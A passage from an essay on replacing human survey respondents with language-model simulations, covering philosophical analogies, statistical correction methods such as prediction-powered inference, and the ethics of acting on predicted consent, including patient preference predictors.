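The analogy is considerably weaker for most simulated surveys, because they aim at percentages, while the legal examples concern individuals. In the bus case, everyone accepts the statistic but disagrees about what it shows about one bus. A pollster wants the statistic itself, and nobody goes to prison if it is wrong. A court that blamed Blue Bus for every accident would be wrong 30% of the time, but someone who only wanted the company's share of accidents could answer 70% and be right, assuming its drivers are no better or worse than others. Similarly, a simulation could be insensitive to what each woman in Utah thinks and still get the percentage right.

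A survey is also statistical evidence, and it is sensitive. If only 40% of Americans trusted their doctors, a random sample of a thousand who answered honestly would almost never show a majority. Thomson's account allows for such evidence, because she doesn't object to statistics as such. In one of her examples, a man says that an employer rejected him because of his race, and shows that the racial mix of its staff differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so the figures have the causal connection that the share of cabs lacks. A poll has one too, because people's opinions cause their answers and the answers determine the percentage.

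Heartland Forward's simulation put trust in physicians at 52.6%. If the true figure had been 40%, whether the simulation came out lower would depend on when trust had fallen. If it had been falling for decades, the articles and old surveys in the training data would have reflected the decline, and the simulated figure would probably have been lower. But if a scandal had lowered trust the month before, a model with the same inputs would have given 52.6% again. So it seems that simulated percentages can be sensitive to old, well-documented opinions but not to recent changes or to opinions nobody has recorded. The comparison with market share works well only in those last two cases.

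Another test is whether an error calls for an explanation. The philosopher Martin Smith, whom Enoch and colleagues discuss, pointed out that some errors do and others don't. If a court wrongly blames Blue Bus because of its market share, there is nothing to explain, since everyone expected this in 30% of cases, but if the court relied on a witness who was wrong, people want to know why. GPT-5.1 predicted that 100% of Pew's panel would be dissatisfied with the country's direction, when the real figure was 69%. An error like that needs a better explanation than bad luck, so by this test a simulated percentage is more like the testimony of a fallible witness than like a market share.

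Philosophers also disagree about whether sensitivity is the right standard. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) replies to Michael Pardo, who thinks the legal standard should be safety instead. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. A simulated estimate of an opinion that barely moves from year to year might well be safe, even though it would miss a sudden change. That gives a toothpaste company some reassurance, but the company can't learn from the simulation whether opinion has stayed stable this year, so it needs some other reason to think so.

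### Imagining and asking

People were predicting each other's answers long before language models existed, often by imagining themselves in the other person's place. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether this makes people more accurate. When the researchers described some of the tests to 336 online workers, about two-thirds predicted that participants told to imagine the other person's view would do better.

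In the first 15 of their 25 experiments, participants judged strangers, for instance by naming the emotion in a photograph or telling real smiles from fake ones. In the next nine, they mostly predicted what a partner or stranger thought of things such as films, jokes and paintings. Across all 25, instructions to imagine the other person's view made people slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. The instructions tended to make people rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. A person's own view can be useful evidence of what someone else thinks, especially a spouse. In an earlier study the researchers cite, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming that they agreed.

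The last experiment compared imagining with asking in 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner rated 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and the other predicted the ratings. The statements came from a set that covers topics like police force and whether one would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners replied in their own words, so the predictors still had to guess the numbers.

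| What the predictor did first | Mean error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence, from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1.46 | 4.9 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 7.05 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 7.00 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 6.65 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 7.55 |

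Asking about everything cut the error by 40%, while imagining increased it. Confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group was far too optimistic, expecting on average to get between 12 and 15 of the 20 exactly right.

Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. Predictors who had asked about half the list did as well on that half as those who had asked about all of it, but did no better on the other half than those who had asked nothing. The researchers expected this because the set was designed so that knowing a person's opinion on one statement helps little in predicting their opinions on the others.

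Not all of this applies to language models. Imagining another person's perspective may make predictions worse only for humans, and a model has read far more than any spouse. Asking also unsurprisingly worked, because the predictors had more or less heard the answers. Eyal and colleagues themselves compare asking to getting exam answers from the teacher.

The difference between thinking harder about old information and getting new information does carry over to simulations. People learned less about their partners from ten years together and five minutes of careful thought than from a short conversation. Pew's researchers had GPT-5.1 write comments on each panel member's profile, which was similar to imagining the partner's day. The comments may have drawn out useful inferences, but they added no new facts about the member.

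The half-list result also suggests that a digital twin should work when a question is related to something in the interview. Opinions in real surveys are often correlated, so a twin can infer a good deal about someone's answers on abortion or welfare from an interview about politics and family. If a question is unrelated to anything in the interview, the twin has no more evidence about the answer than the predictors had about the statements they skipped.

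Predictors who had imagined their partner's day rated themselves about as confident as those who had asked their partner about it. A minister reading a fluent set of simulated answers may likewise be unable to tell how accurate they are, though nobody has tested this on ministers.

### Measuring and forecasting

A common objection is that a survey measures opinion while a simulation forecasts it. Bickley points out that a survey collects responses from people in a particular society at a particular moment. A synthetic sample depends instead on the model's training data, the wording of its instructions and the restrictions its developers have imposed.

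Defenders of simulation reply that all measurement uses models. Someone who reads a liquid thermometer assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. A pollster assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, and that they understood the question in the same way. Eyal and colleagues grant that self-reports can be wrong, since people may lie or not know their own minds, but they cite evidence that reports of conscious attitudes are still consistently the best predictors of behaviour.

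The defenders are right about this, so critics can't object to simulations merely because they involve a model. But a thermometer measures a room's temperature because its reading depends on how warm the room is now. A good weather forecast may be more accurate than a bad thermometer, but it isn't a measurement of the room, because it won't change if someone opens a window. A survey with a poor sample is like a bad thermometer. It may be inaccurate, but its result still depends partly on what people currently think.

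A measuring instrument should also give the same reading when what it measures hasn't changed, and models have trouble with this. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the order and labelling of the options affect a model's answers, and they warn against treating "survey-shaped output" as valid evidence. People's answers also depend on the wording and order of questions, so models differ from people in degree here.

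Whether a simulation measures anything depends on its inputs. Aaru gives its simulated people the latest news, which makes their answers depend on events but not on how real people reacted to them. If two countries had identical newspapers and demographics, but the same scandal left one public furious and the other indifferent, a simulation using only those inputs could not tell them apart. If a hospital gives a model this week's patient complaints, however, the output does depend on what some patients now think. That is closer to measurement, although it leaves out patients who never complain.

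Some critics want more than a good record of matching human answers. In Sawtooth Software's *Why Synthetic Survey Data Isn't Real Data*, Chapman argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model's responses to resemble people's, and that past resemblance doesn't prove the method works. The first claim seems too strong, because people wrote most of the text that the models learned from. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) describes the underlying disagreement between reliabilists, who are satisfied with good performance, and others who also want to know how a simulation gets its results, since a flawed procedure can produce correct ones.

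Understanding the mechanism would help people judge when to trust a simulation, but it wouldn't answer the information argument. Flórez Sánchez uses a scale model of a bridge to show how scientists can learn about one thing by studying another. Engineers who understood such a model completely could learn from it that the design will sway in a strong wind, which they may not have worked out from the drawings. But they couldn't learn from it that a bolt in the real bridge has rusted through.

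## Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

A company that doubts its simulated customers can still use them if it applies statistical calibration, which corrects the simulated result with real answers to the same question. Hullman and colleagues recommend this for research that aims to settle a question, because they think researchers can almost never show that simulated answers are good enough on their own.

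### When simulated answers could stand alone

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) derives two conditions for using a model's output in place of human data without correction. The model must not have seen the test material in training, and its errors must leave the researcher's final estimate unchanged.

Economists call a breach of the first condition training leakage. A model that has already seen a test's questions or results will usually do better on the test than on new questions. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. Researchers can avoid leakage by testing a model with fixed, published weights on material that appeared after its release. They can also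 list every question they care about and test the model on a random selection, because the model is then no more likely to have seen the tested questions than the others. This second method doesn't cover questions that can't be listed in advance, such as those about a future scandal.

The condition on errors is harder to meet, even for a very accurate model. Suppose half of all women and half of all men favour some policy, and a model predicts the answers of each group with 90% accuracy. If all its mistakes about women turn a no into a yes, and all its mistakes about men turn a yes into a no, predicted support will be 60% among women and 40% among men. The estimate of overall support will still be correct, at 50%, but an analyst who used the predictions to compare women and men would find a 20-point gap that doesn't exist.

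Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's yes-or-no labels matched human labels 90% of the time. When Egami and colleagues used the model's labels in an ordinary regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

Checking that the errors are harmless takes human answers. For a simple average,

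average human answer = average simulated answer − average error.

A researcher who knew the average error in the simulated answers could subtract it to get the average human answer, but the only way to learn that error is to find out what people answer. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a researcher who could be confident of knowing the average error would no longer need the simulation.

A rough estimate of a model's error can be useful even without certainty about it. If the model predicts people fairly well, its errors vary less from person to person than their answers do. Correction is worth trying because a sample of 500 people can then measure the average error more precisely than it can measure the average answer.

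### How the correction works

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A researcher needs a human sample, simulated answers for the same people, and simulated answers for a much larger group from the same population. The estimate is

H − λ(S₁ − S₂),

where H is the average human answer, S₁ is the average simulated answer for the people in the human sample, and S₂ is the average simulated answer for the larger group. The number λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the simulation gets.

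Suppose a city draws 500 residents at random from its register and asks them about a congestion charge, and 52% support it. A model given only the register data predicts 60% support among those 500 and 61% among 10,000 other residents. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 61) = 53%. With λ = 0.33, it is about 52.3%. The simulation alone would have given 61%, with a conventional margin of error of only about one point.

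The model's overestimate affects both simulated figures, so it cancels out. If the model had predicted 80% and 81%, the corrected estimate would be the same. The correction depends only on the one-point gap, which suggests that the 500 happen to include slightly too few of the sort of people who support the charge. Pollsters make a similar adjustment when they weight a sample with too few young people. Survey statisticians had equivalent formulas decades ago, called the difference estimator and the regression estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch*.

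This also explains how simulated answers can improve an estimate even if they add no new evidence about what people think. The city has gained information about who the other 10,000 residents are, and the model uses it to predict their answers. The city can then use the 500 real answers to check how accurate the model's predictions are.

The correction also protects against a bad choice of prompt. Ludwig and colleagues had five models label news headlines as good or bad for a company, with nine prompts each, and related the labels to the company's share price. Some combinations of model and prompt gave effects in opposite directions. A researcher without human labels couldn't have known which to believe, and a dishonest one could have kept trying prompts until the desired result appeared. With a correction, every prompt gives an estimate of the same quantity, and a bad prompt only makes the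 estimate less precise.

### How many people a simulation is worth

The effective sample size is the number of real respondents needed to match the precision of the human and simulated answers combined. It depends mostly on r, the correlation between simulated and real answers across individuals.

Call the number of people in the human sample n and the number in the larger group N. Let σ be the standard deviation of the human answers and τ that of the simulated ones. The variance of the corrected estimate, which measures how much it would change from one random sample to another, is

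(σ² − 2λrστ + λ²τ²)/n + λ²τ²/N.

The first part comes from the human sample and the second from the larger group. The value of λ that makes the total smallest is

λ = r(σ/τ) × N/(N + n),

and substituting this back gives a variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 − r²N/(N + n)).

A purely human sample of m people would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 − r²N/(N + n)),

which is the effective sample size. For the city's 500 residents, it works out as follows:

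| Correlation r | Worth with 10,000 simulated residents | Margin of error, in points | Worth with unlimited simulated residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 520 | 4.3 | 521 |
| 0.35 | 566 | 4.1 | 570 |
| 0.5 | 656 | 3.8 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 938 | 3.2 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,188 | 2.1 | 2,632 |

The last column shows that a bigger simulation helps little, so the size of a simulated population is the wrong number for a seller to advertise. At a correlation of 0.35, going from 10,000 simulated residents to a million would help as much as interviewing about four more people.

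The choice of λ also matters. At a correlation of 0.35, the best λ is about a third. With λ = 1, the 500 residents would give a less precise estimate than 400 would without the simulation, because the simulation would add more noise than it removed. For a yes-or-no question like this one, λ = 1 helps only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

Whether simulation saves money also depends on r. Suppose a human interview costs $5 and a simulated one costs 3 cents. Simulating all 10,500 residents would cost $315. At a correlation of 0.35, this adds as much precision as 66 more interviews, which would have cost $330, so the city roughly breaks even. At 0.7, it replaces interviews that would have cost about $2,190. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) gives a method for finding in advance the mix of people and predictions that provides the most precision for a given budget.

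### What researchers have gained so far

The correlations in actual studies seem closer to 0.35 than to 0.7. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. By the formula above, a gain of that size implies a correlation of about 0.35, with slightly more than half of the gain coming from the first 10,000 simulated decisions.

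*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three questions from American surveys. The questions were about what people had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of their decisions. For each question, the researchers simulated answers with four fairly small language models and used 100 human answers to correct the results. Simulation alone missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the simulation method. Correction with a well-chosen λ reduced the error to about 3% to 5%.

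The combination did well mostly because of the 100 people, whose answers would have been right on average without any model. The procedure for choosing λ gave the simulation little weight, averaging about 0.15 on the food question, 0.3 on living standards and 0.05 on the Supreme Court. The effective sample size rose by 14% in the best case, for food, and by 1% to 7% on average across the questions. When Krsteski and colleagues set λ to 1 instead, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43% on average.

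The method works better when the model labels documents than when it predicts people's responses. Ludwig and colleagues took samples of 5,000 congressional bills, revealed human topic labels for 250 of them, and used these to correct a model's labels for the rest. In every case they tested, the corrected estimates were closer to the truth on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Trained readers will mostly agree on the topic of a bill about national parks, and the model can find that topic in the text, but it can't find a resident's view of a congestion charge in the register.

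In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the team's work, Hullman suggests that gains have stayed below about 15% partly because human behaviour is so noisy. Noise can't be the whole explanation. If a model knew everyone's settled opinion and missed only the random variation in their answers, r² would equal the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. A 13% gain implies an r² of only about 0.12, and people are rarely that inconsistent.

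So the models are probably also missing much that is stable about people. Hullman and colleagues note that many people's political views don't fit together, so knowing some of them doesn't reveal the others. More information about each person would help, and digital twins do predict people better than demographic personas do. But the correction needs the same information about everyone in the larger group. If the city wanted to use two-hour interviews, it would have to interview the other 10,000 residents too, and it could simply ask them about the charge then. Twins are therefore most useful to an organisation that already has a large panel with years of past answers and wants to put a new question to only some of its members.

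### Where the correction fails

PPI removes the model's errors but not those of the human sample. Suppose only 45% of the city's residents support the charge, but supporters are more likely to reply, so 52% of respondents are in favour. The corrected estimate will still be close to 52%, and the simulated answers will make this wrong figure look slightly more certain. Polls have this problem too, and it is worse in studies of undergraduates or paid online volunteers, because those groups were never random samples of the public. Hullman and colleagues describe a newer method, by Guerdan and colleagues, that also reweights the human sample. It gives valid results, but only if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right.

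A correction also applies only to the question that people answered. The city can't use its 500 answers about the congestion charge to correct a simulated survey about parking fees, because the model's errors may be quite different there. If the city assumes the errors are similar, it is again trusting a model because that model did well on other questions. Even for a single question, a correction that reduces the overall error can increase the error for some groups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied their overall correction to seven groups in the food survey, the error fell for six but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

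Correcting with a small human sample can also make an accurate simulation worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The researchers treated 74 of the 1,466 respondents as the human sample and tried to estimate the average ratings of the rest. The true averages were 2.04 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones. The crudest simulation gave 1.77 and 3.45, and the correction improved these to 2.12 and 3.08. The best simulation was already nearly perfect, at 2.02 and 3.13, and the correction moved it to 2.11 and 3.07. The corrected figures were almost the same for every prompting method, and were presumably close to the averages of the 74 people. The correction had replaced the model's errors with the sampling error of a small group. This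 usually improves the estimates, but a researcher can't know in advance when it will make them worse.

The formula for the effective sample size also assumes that the researcher knows the best λ, but λ has to be estimated from the same few people. The claim by Angelopoulos and colleagues that their improved version always does better than human answers alone holds only for large samples. Mani and colleagues calculated that in small samples, when answers follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 people and 0.10 for 100. Estimating λ from the same sample also tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Splitting the sample, so that one half determines λ for the other, fixes the intervals but raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 for 20 people. Researchers with small samples have the most reason to want help,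 but at the correlations seen in practice, a researcher with 20 respondents might gain nothing.

Researchers also can't use the same people to train a model and to correct it. The model may memorise their answers, so that its errors for them look close to zero and the correction changes little. When Choi and colleagues trained a model on their 74 respondents, one version put the average for false claims at 1.57, far below the true 2.04, and the correction moved it only to 1.58. Krsteski and colleagues compared ways to divide 1,000 human answers between the two purposes. The error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for the correction, whereas the common practice is to train on all of them.

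Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which is that once researchers have enough human answers to measure a model's errors reliably, they may have enough to answer the question without the model. For an ordinary opinion poll, a gain of 13% is hardly worth the effort. It could matter more in a trial of a health intervention, where each participant is expensive and a slightly larger sample may determine whether researchers can detect an effect. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe their software for such experiments in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*. The software makes the method easy to use, but every study still needs real participants.

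### Simulation as a pilot

Researchers don't need to correct simulated answers if they use them only to decide what to test on people. Hullman and colleagues call this simulate-then-validate. A lab could use a model to rank new ideas, and also to choose which published findings to test again, by checking which ones disappear in simulation when the details of the experiment change slightly.

Screening ideas with a model may not save much effort, though. Most ideas that researchers try don't work, and many real effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the model can hide a real effect or create a false one. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, discussed by Hullman and colleagues, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both mistakes were on smaller effects. Cui and colleagues' models also showed many effects that human studies had not.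 Small human pilots are unreliable too, but their errors mostly shrink as participants are added, unlike a model's bias.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs publish how they used simulations alongside their final human results, so that others can learn how far to trust the model's rankings of designs. Labs would also have to test a few designs that the model ranked low, or the record would cover only those it ranked high.

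A more promising kind of pilot looks for faults in the questions and sets the simulated answers aside. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gives a draft survey to 50 simulated participants and records the model's reasoning before each answer. A second model then searches this reasoning for signs that participants would understand a question in different ways. One draft question asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past month. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "not sure", while one who knew a lot answered "often" because they would be better at spotting it. The question was therefore measuring how well people recognise AI content as well as how much of it they see.

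Hazra and colleagues compared the simulation system with a pilot on six paid participants and with a language model that criticised the same survey without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3. The average rating was 2.44 for the simulation, 2.31 for the plain model and 1.53 for the human participants. The difference between the two AI methods was not statistically significant, but the simulation found 49 serious faults that the plain model missed, and missed 11 that the plain model found. The comparison covered only one survey, and the simulation system used a newer model to write its criticisms than the plain method did, so some of its advantage may not come from simulating participants.

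The system can help find faulty questions without imitating anyone accurately, because researchers can check a suspected fault by rereading the question. In a survey of women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, it flagged questions about whether "the wife" could use her husband's phone, since many of the women in the study were widowed or had never married. The researcher agreed at once, without needing to know how many real respondents would have been confused or whether the simulated women resembled them. Finding no fault is less informative, because real participants may still misunderstand a question even if fifty simulated ones find nothing wrong with it.

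## What feedback does besides inform

A model that never made mistakes would need no human sample to correct it. Some people think a decision-maker with such a model should still ask, because an answer can do more than inform. Suppose a housing association wants to replace the kitchens in a block of flats, and the model predicts that a tenant called Maria would agree. If the association asks her and she says yes, she has given the builders permission to come in. She could also refuse, agree on condition that they wait until after her exams, or say that the association should be asking about the leaking roof. If the association promises to wait and the builders come early, she can accuse it of breaking its word.

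A perfect model would predict all of this, even the remark about the roof. But predicting a bargain doesn't commit the association to it, so the association would break no promise by sending the builders early. It is harder to say whether Maria loses anything if the model correctly predicts that she would simply say yes and the association goes ahead without asking her.

### Hypothetical consent

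Philosophers use "hypothetical consent" to mean the consent someone would have given if asked. Much of the modern debate concerns John Rawls, who defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or convictions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was willing to assume that they would agree, but denied that this would bind anyone, writing that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

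Dworkin gives the example of a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the pack is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand. The other refuses because he is about to win, although he would certainly have accepted a rule of abandoning the hand in such cases if someone had raised the matter before the game. Dworkin thinks this shows only that the rule is fair. Its fairness is a reason to follow it, and the agreement he never made adds no further reason. A real agreement would have added one, even if the player had misjudged his own interests when he made it.

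Sometimes the hypothetical agreement doesn't suggest that the terms are fair. The player might have accepted almost any rule because he badly wanted a game, in which case he was lucky that nobody insisted on one. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that Maria would accept a steep rent increase rather than risk losing her flat, but that wouldn't make the increase fair. It also matters when the person would have agreed. Dworkin imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and a court plainly shouldn't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

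Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out a more general version of the argument and then resists it. Suppose doctors may give an unconscious woman a blood transfusion because she would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live. Then it seems the doctors may treat her simply because she wants to live, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification.

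Enoch replies that an intermediate fact can still matter. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. A doctor may also need to know only that the patient would consent, whether out of fear of death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who need the same transfusion and would benefit from it equally. One is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious objection to transfusions. Neither patient has said anything, yet the doctor seems to have more reason to hesitate before treating the Christian Scientist, and the natural explanation is that she would have refused.

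Other defenders claim less for hypothetical consent. According to Enoch, Arthur Kuflik argues that it can be morally relevant even if it never settles by itself whether an action is permissible. Cynthia Stark, as Enoch reads her, thinks that a person's hypothetical consent directly affects only that person's own reasons. On her view, if Maria would agree after thinking it over, that may give Maria a reason to agree, but it doesn't give the association permission.

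Enoch explains the disagreement by separating two things that consent protects. Nonalienation is living by your deepest commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say over matters that are yours to decide. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, since a doctor who correctly predicts the Christian Scientist's refusal can act on her values, but it can't serve sovereignty. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but she is overriding a decision that belongs to him, even if she can prove that he would give up salt after more thought.

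Enoch takes a case from Japa Pallikkathayil that is especially problematic for acting on predictions. You want to borrow a book from the office of a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking. The prediction that he would say yes is correct, but acting on it still wrongs him. It would be better to predict whether he would mind if you took the book without asking. A perfect model would sometimes predict that he would, so even someone who trusts predictions completely would have to ask in those cases.

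### Patients who cannot answer

Medicine has tested these ideas most thoroughly, because some patients can't answer and someone else has to decide for them. Dworkin makes an exception for such patients. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would accept a transfusion, and if he would, he "has lost nothing by not being consulted".

In many countries a surrogate, usually a close relative, has to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Surrogates are not very good at answering the factual question. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates separately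 predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but 58% for scenarios involving dementia.

Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. Eyal and colleagues found, by contrast, that couples predicted each other's opinions much better after asking about them. But those couples discussed the exact statements in the test, whereas a family discussing the end of life may never mention ventilators or feeding tubes.

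Even the 68% may overstate how well surrogates predict. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered four choices a stroke patient might face, each involving a standard clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but the study's counts also show how often they would have been right by always giving the patients' most common answer.

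| Choice | Surrogates right | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates would have been more accurate in all four cases if they had been told what most patients want and had predicted that for every patient. They also rarely identified the patients who wanted something else. Five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and surrogates identified one of them.

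If relatives add so little, a statistical rule might do just as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a simple one based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier than average, since many were familiar ones such as a permanent coma.

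In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey large numbers of people about their characteristics, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an unconscious patient with the people surveyed. In 2024 Brian Earp and others proposed the P4, a language-model version that uses the patient's own messages and records. It would also predict how certain the patient was, and how much the patient would have wanted the family involved.

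Tests have started only recently. Starke and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants and reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%. According to the Technical University of Munich's notice, *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, the model predicted what treatment people over 50 would want after a cardiac arrest, and did as well as or better than participants' actual relatives. Starke had earlier been among the critics who thought it too optimistic to expect a reliable personalised predictor soon. Nobody had formally tested the language-model version by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they were still working on a prototype.

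All these figures come from people who were well enough to answer hypothetical questions. Earp and colleagues admit that nobody can check a prediction with the patient it concerns, because the patient may die or may recover but be changed by the illness. They suggest studying patients shortly before they lose the capacity to decide and again if they recover, which would help but wouldn't remove the problem.

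### Objections to predicting patients' wishes

Some critics, including Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, think even an accurate predictor could fail to respect patients if it ignored their reasons. A woman who refuses a feeding tube because of what she saw her mother go through might object if doctors withheld it because her age and education predicted she would refuse. A personalised predictor would partly meet this objection, because it would draw on what she wrote about her mother. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* adds that critics don't demand as much from relatives. If a husband knows from a recent conversation that his wife would refuse the tube, doctors will listen to him even if he doesn't know her reasons.

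This seems a good reply to the demand that a machine appreciate the patient's reasons. It is less effective against Jakob Mainz's objection that people may care how others work out their wishes. A patient might hate having a model read her social media posts, even if it reached the right answer. The proposal's defenders would let people decline the predictor in advance or limit what it reads. That would probably satisfy her, but it depends on someone asking her while she can still answer.

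People also disagree about who should have the final say. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it, whatever the patient would have preferred. Patients may see this differently. In research that the 2024 proposal cites, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement once they learned that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues raised the underlying question in 2007, when they asked whether it matters more which decision doctors reach or who makes it, and improving a model's accuracy wouldn't settle that question.

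One of the more attractive suggestions, which Earp and colleagues credit to Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, avoids much of this dispute. While a person is still well, a predictor could draft her advance directive, the document that sets out the treatment she would want. She could then correct and approve the draft. The model would save her most of the work, but the doctors would later be following her own decision.

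### People who could have answered

The medical case gives little support to an organisation that could ask people but doesn't. An unconscious patient can't answer, so a doctor who relies on a prediction takes no decision away from him. The alternative is a guess by a relative or the doctor. But the association could phone Maria at home. If it acts on a prediction about her instead, it chooses to make a decision that she could have made herself.

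Enoch gives an example that falls between the two. A stranger who doesn't speak your language is about to step onto a dangerous bridge, and the interpreter will arrive too late to warn him. You may be justified in holding him back because he would agree if he knew about the danger. But if he still wants to cross after the interpreter explains, you would need a much better reason to keep holding him.

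In practice, there is no sharp line between being unable to ask people and simply not asking them. AI developers could ask raters about any particular output but not about every one, and a hospital could question bereaved parents but might hurt them by doing so. Both are stronger reasons to rely on predictions than saving money. If expense alone counted as being unable to ask, organisations with cheap simulations would always have an excuse not to ask anyone.

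The stakes also matter. In a footnote, Enoch mentions gently waking a sleeping passenger when the train reaches its last stop. Hardly anyone would object, and no one could ask first without waking them.

It also matters whether people will get a say later. A drinks company that uses a simulation to decide whether to advertise cherry cola takes nothing from its customers, who had no right to choose its adverts and can still refuse to buy the drink. But residents who dislike a congestion charge will have to pay it anyway, so a city deciding whether to introduce one has more reason to ask them, even if its simulation is as accurate as the company's.

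### Inclusion and democratic authority

According to eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025), public institutions are turning to AI to predict how rural voters might react to climate laws or how a neighbourhood might respond to new zoning rules. Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deep commitments would be better than one that ignored them, but it would still be a dictatorship because its people would have no say.

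Suppose a perfect model predicts the winner of next month's election, and the government cancels the vote and installs her. Voters get the leader they would have chosen, but nobody has voted for her, and she owes her job to whoever decided to trust the model. The losing side has no ballots to recount and can only ask someone to run the model again.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case about research. It reviews proposals to replace human participants with language models in order to lower costs and diversify data, and argues that they conflict with the values research with people is supposed to serve, namely representation, inclusion and understanding. A software company could simulate a hundred blind users and report more diverse test results, although no blind person had any influence on the product. The objection is most convincing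 when participants help shape what a company builds. It is weaker against replacing a five-minute online survey, since respondents rarely have much influence anyway.

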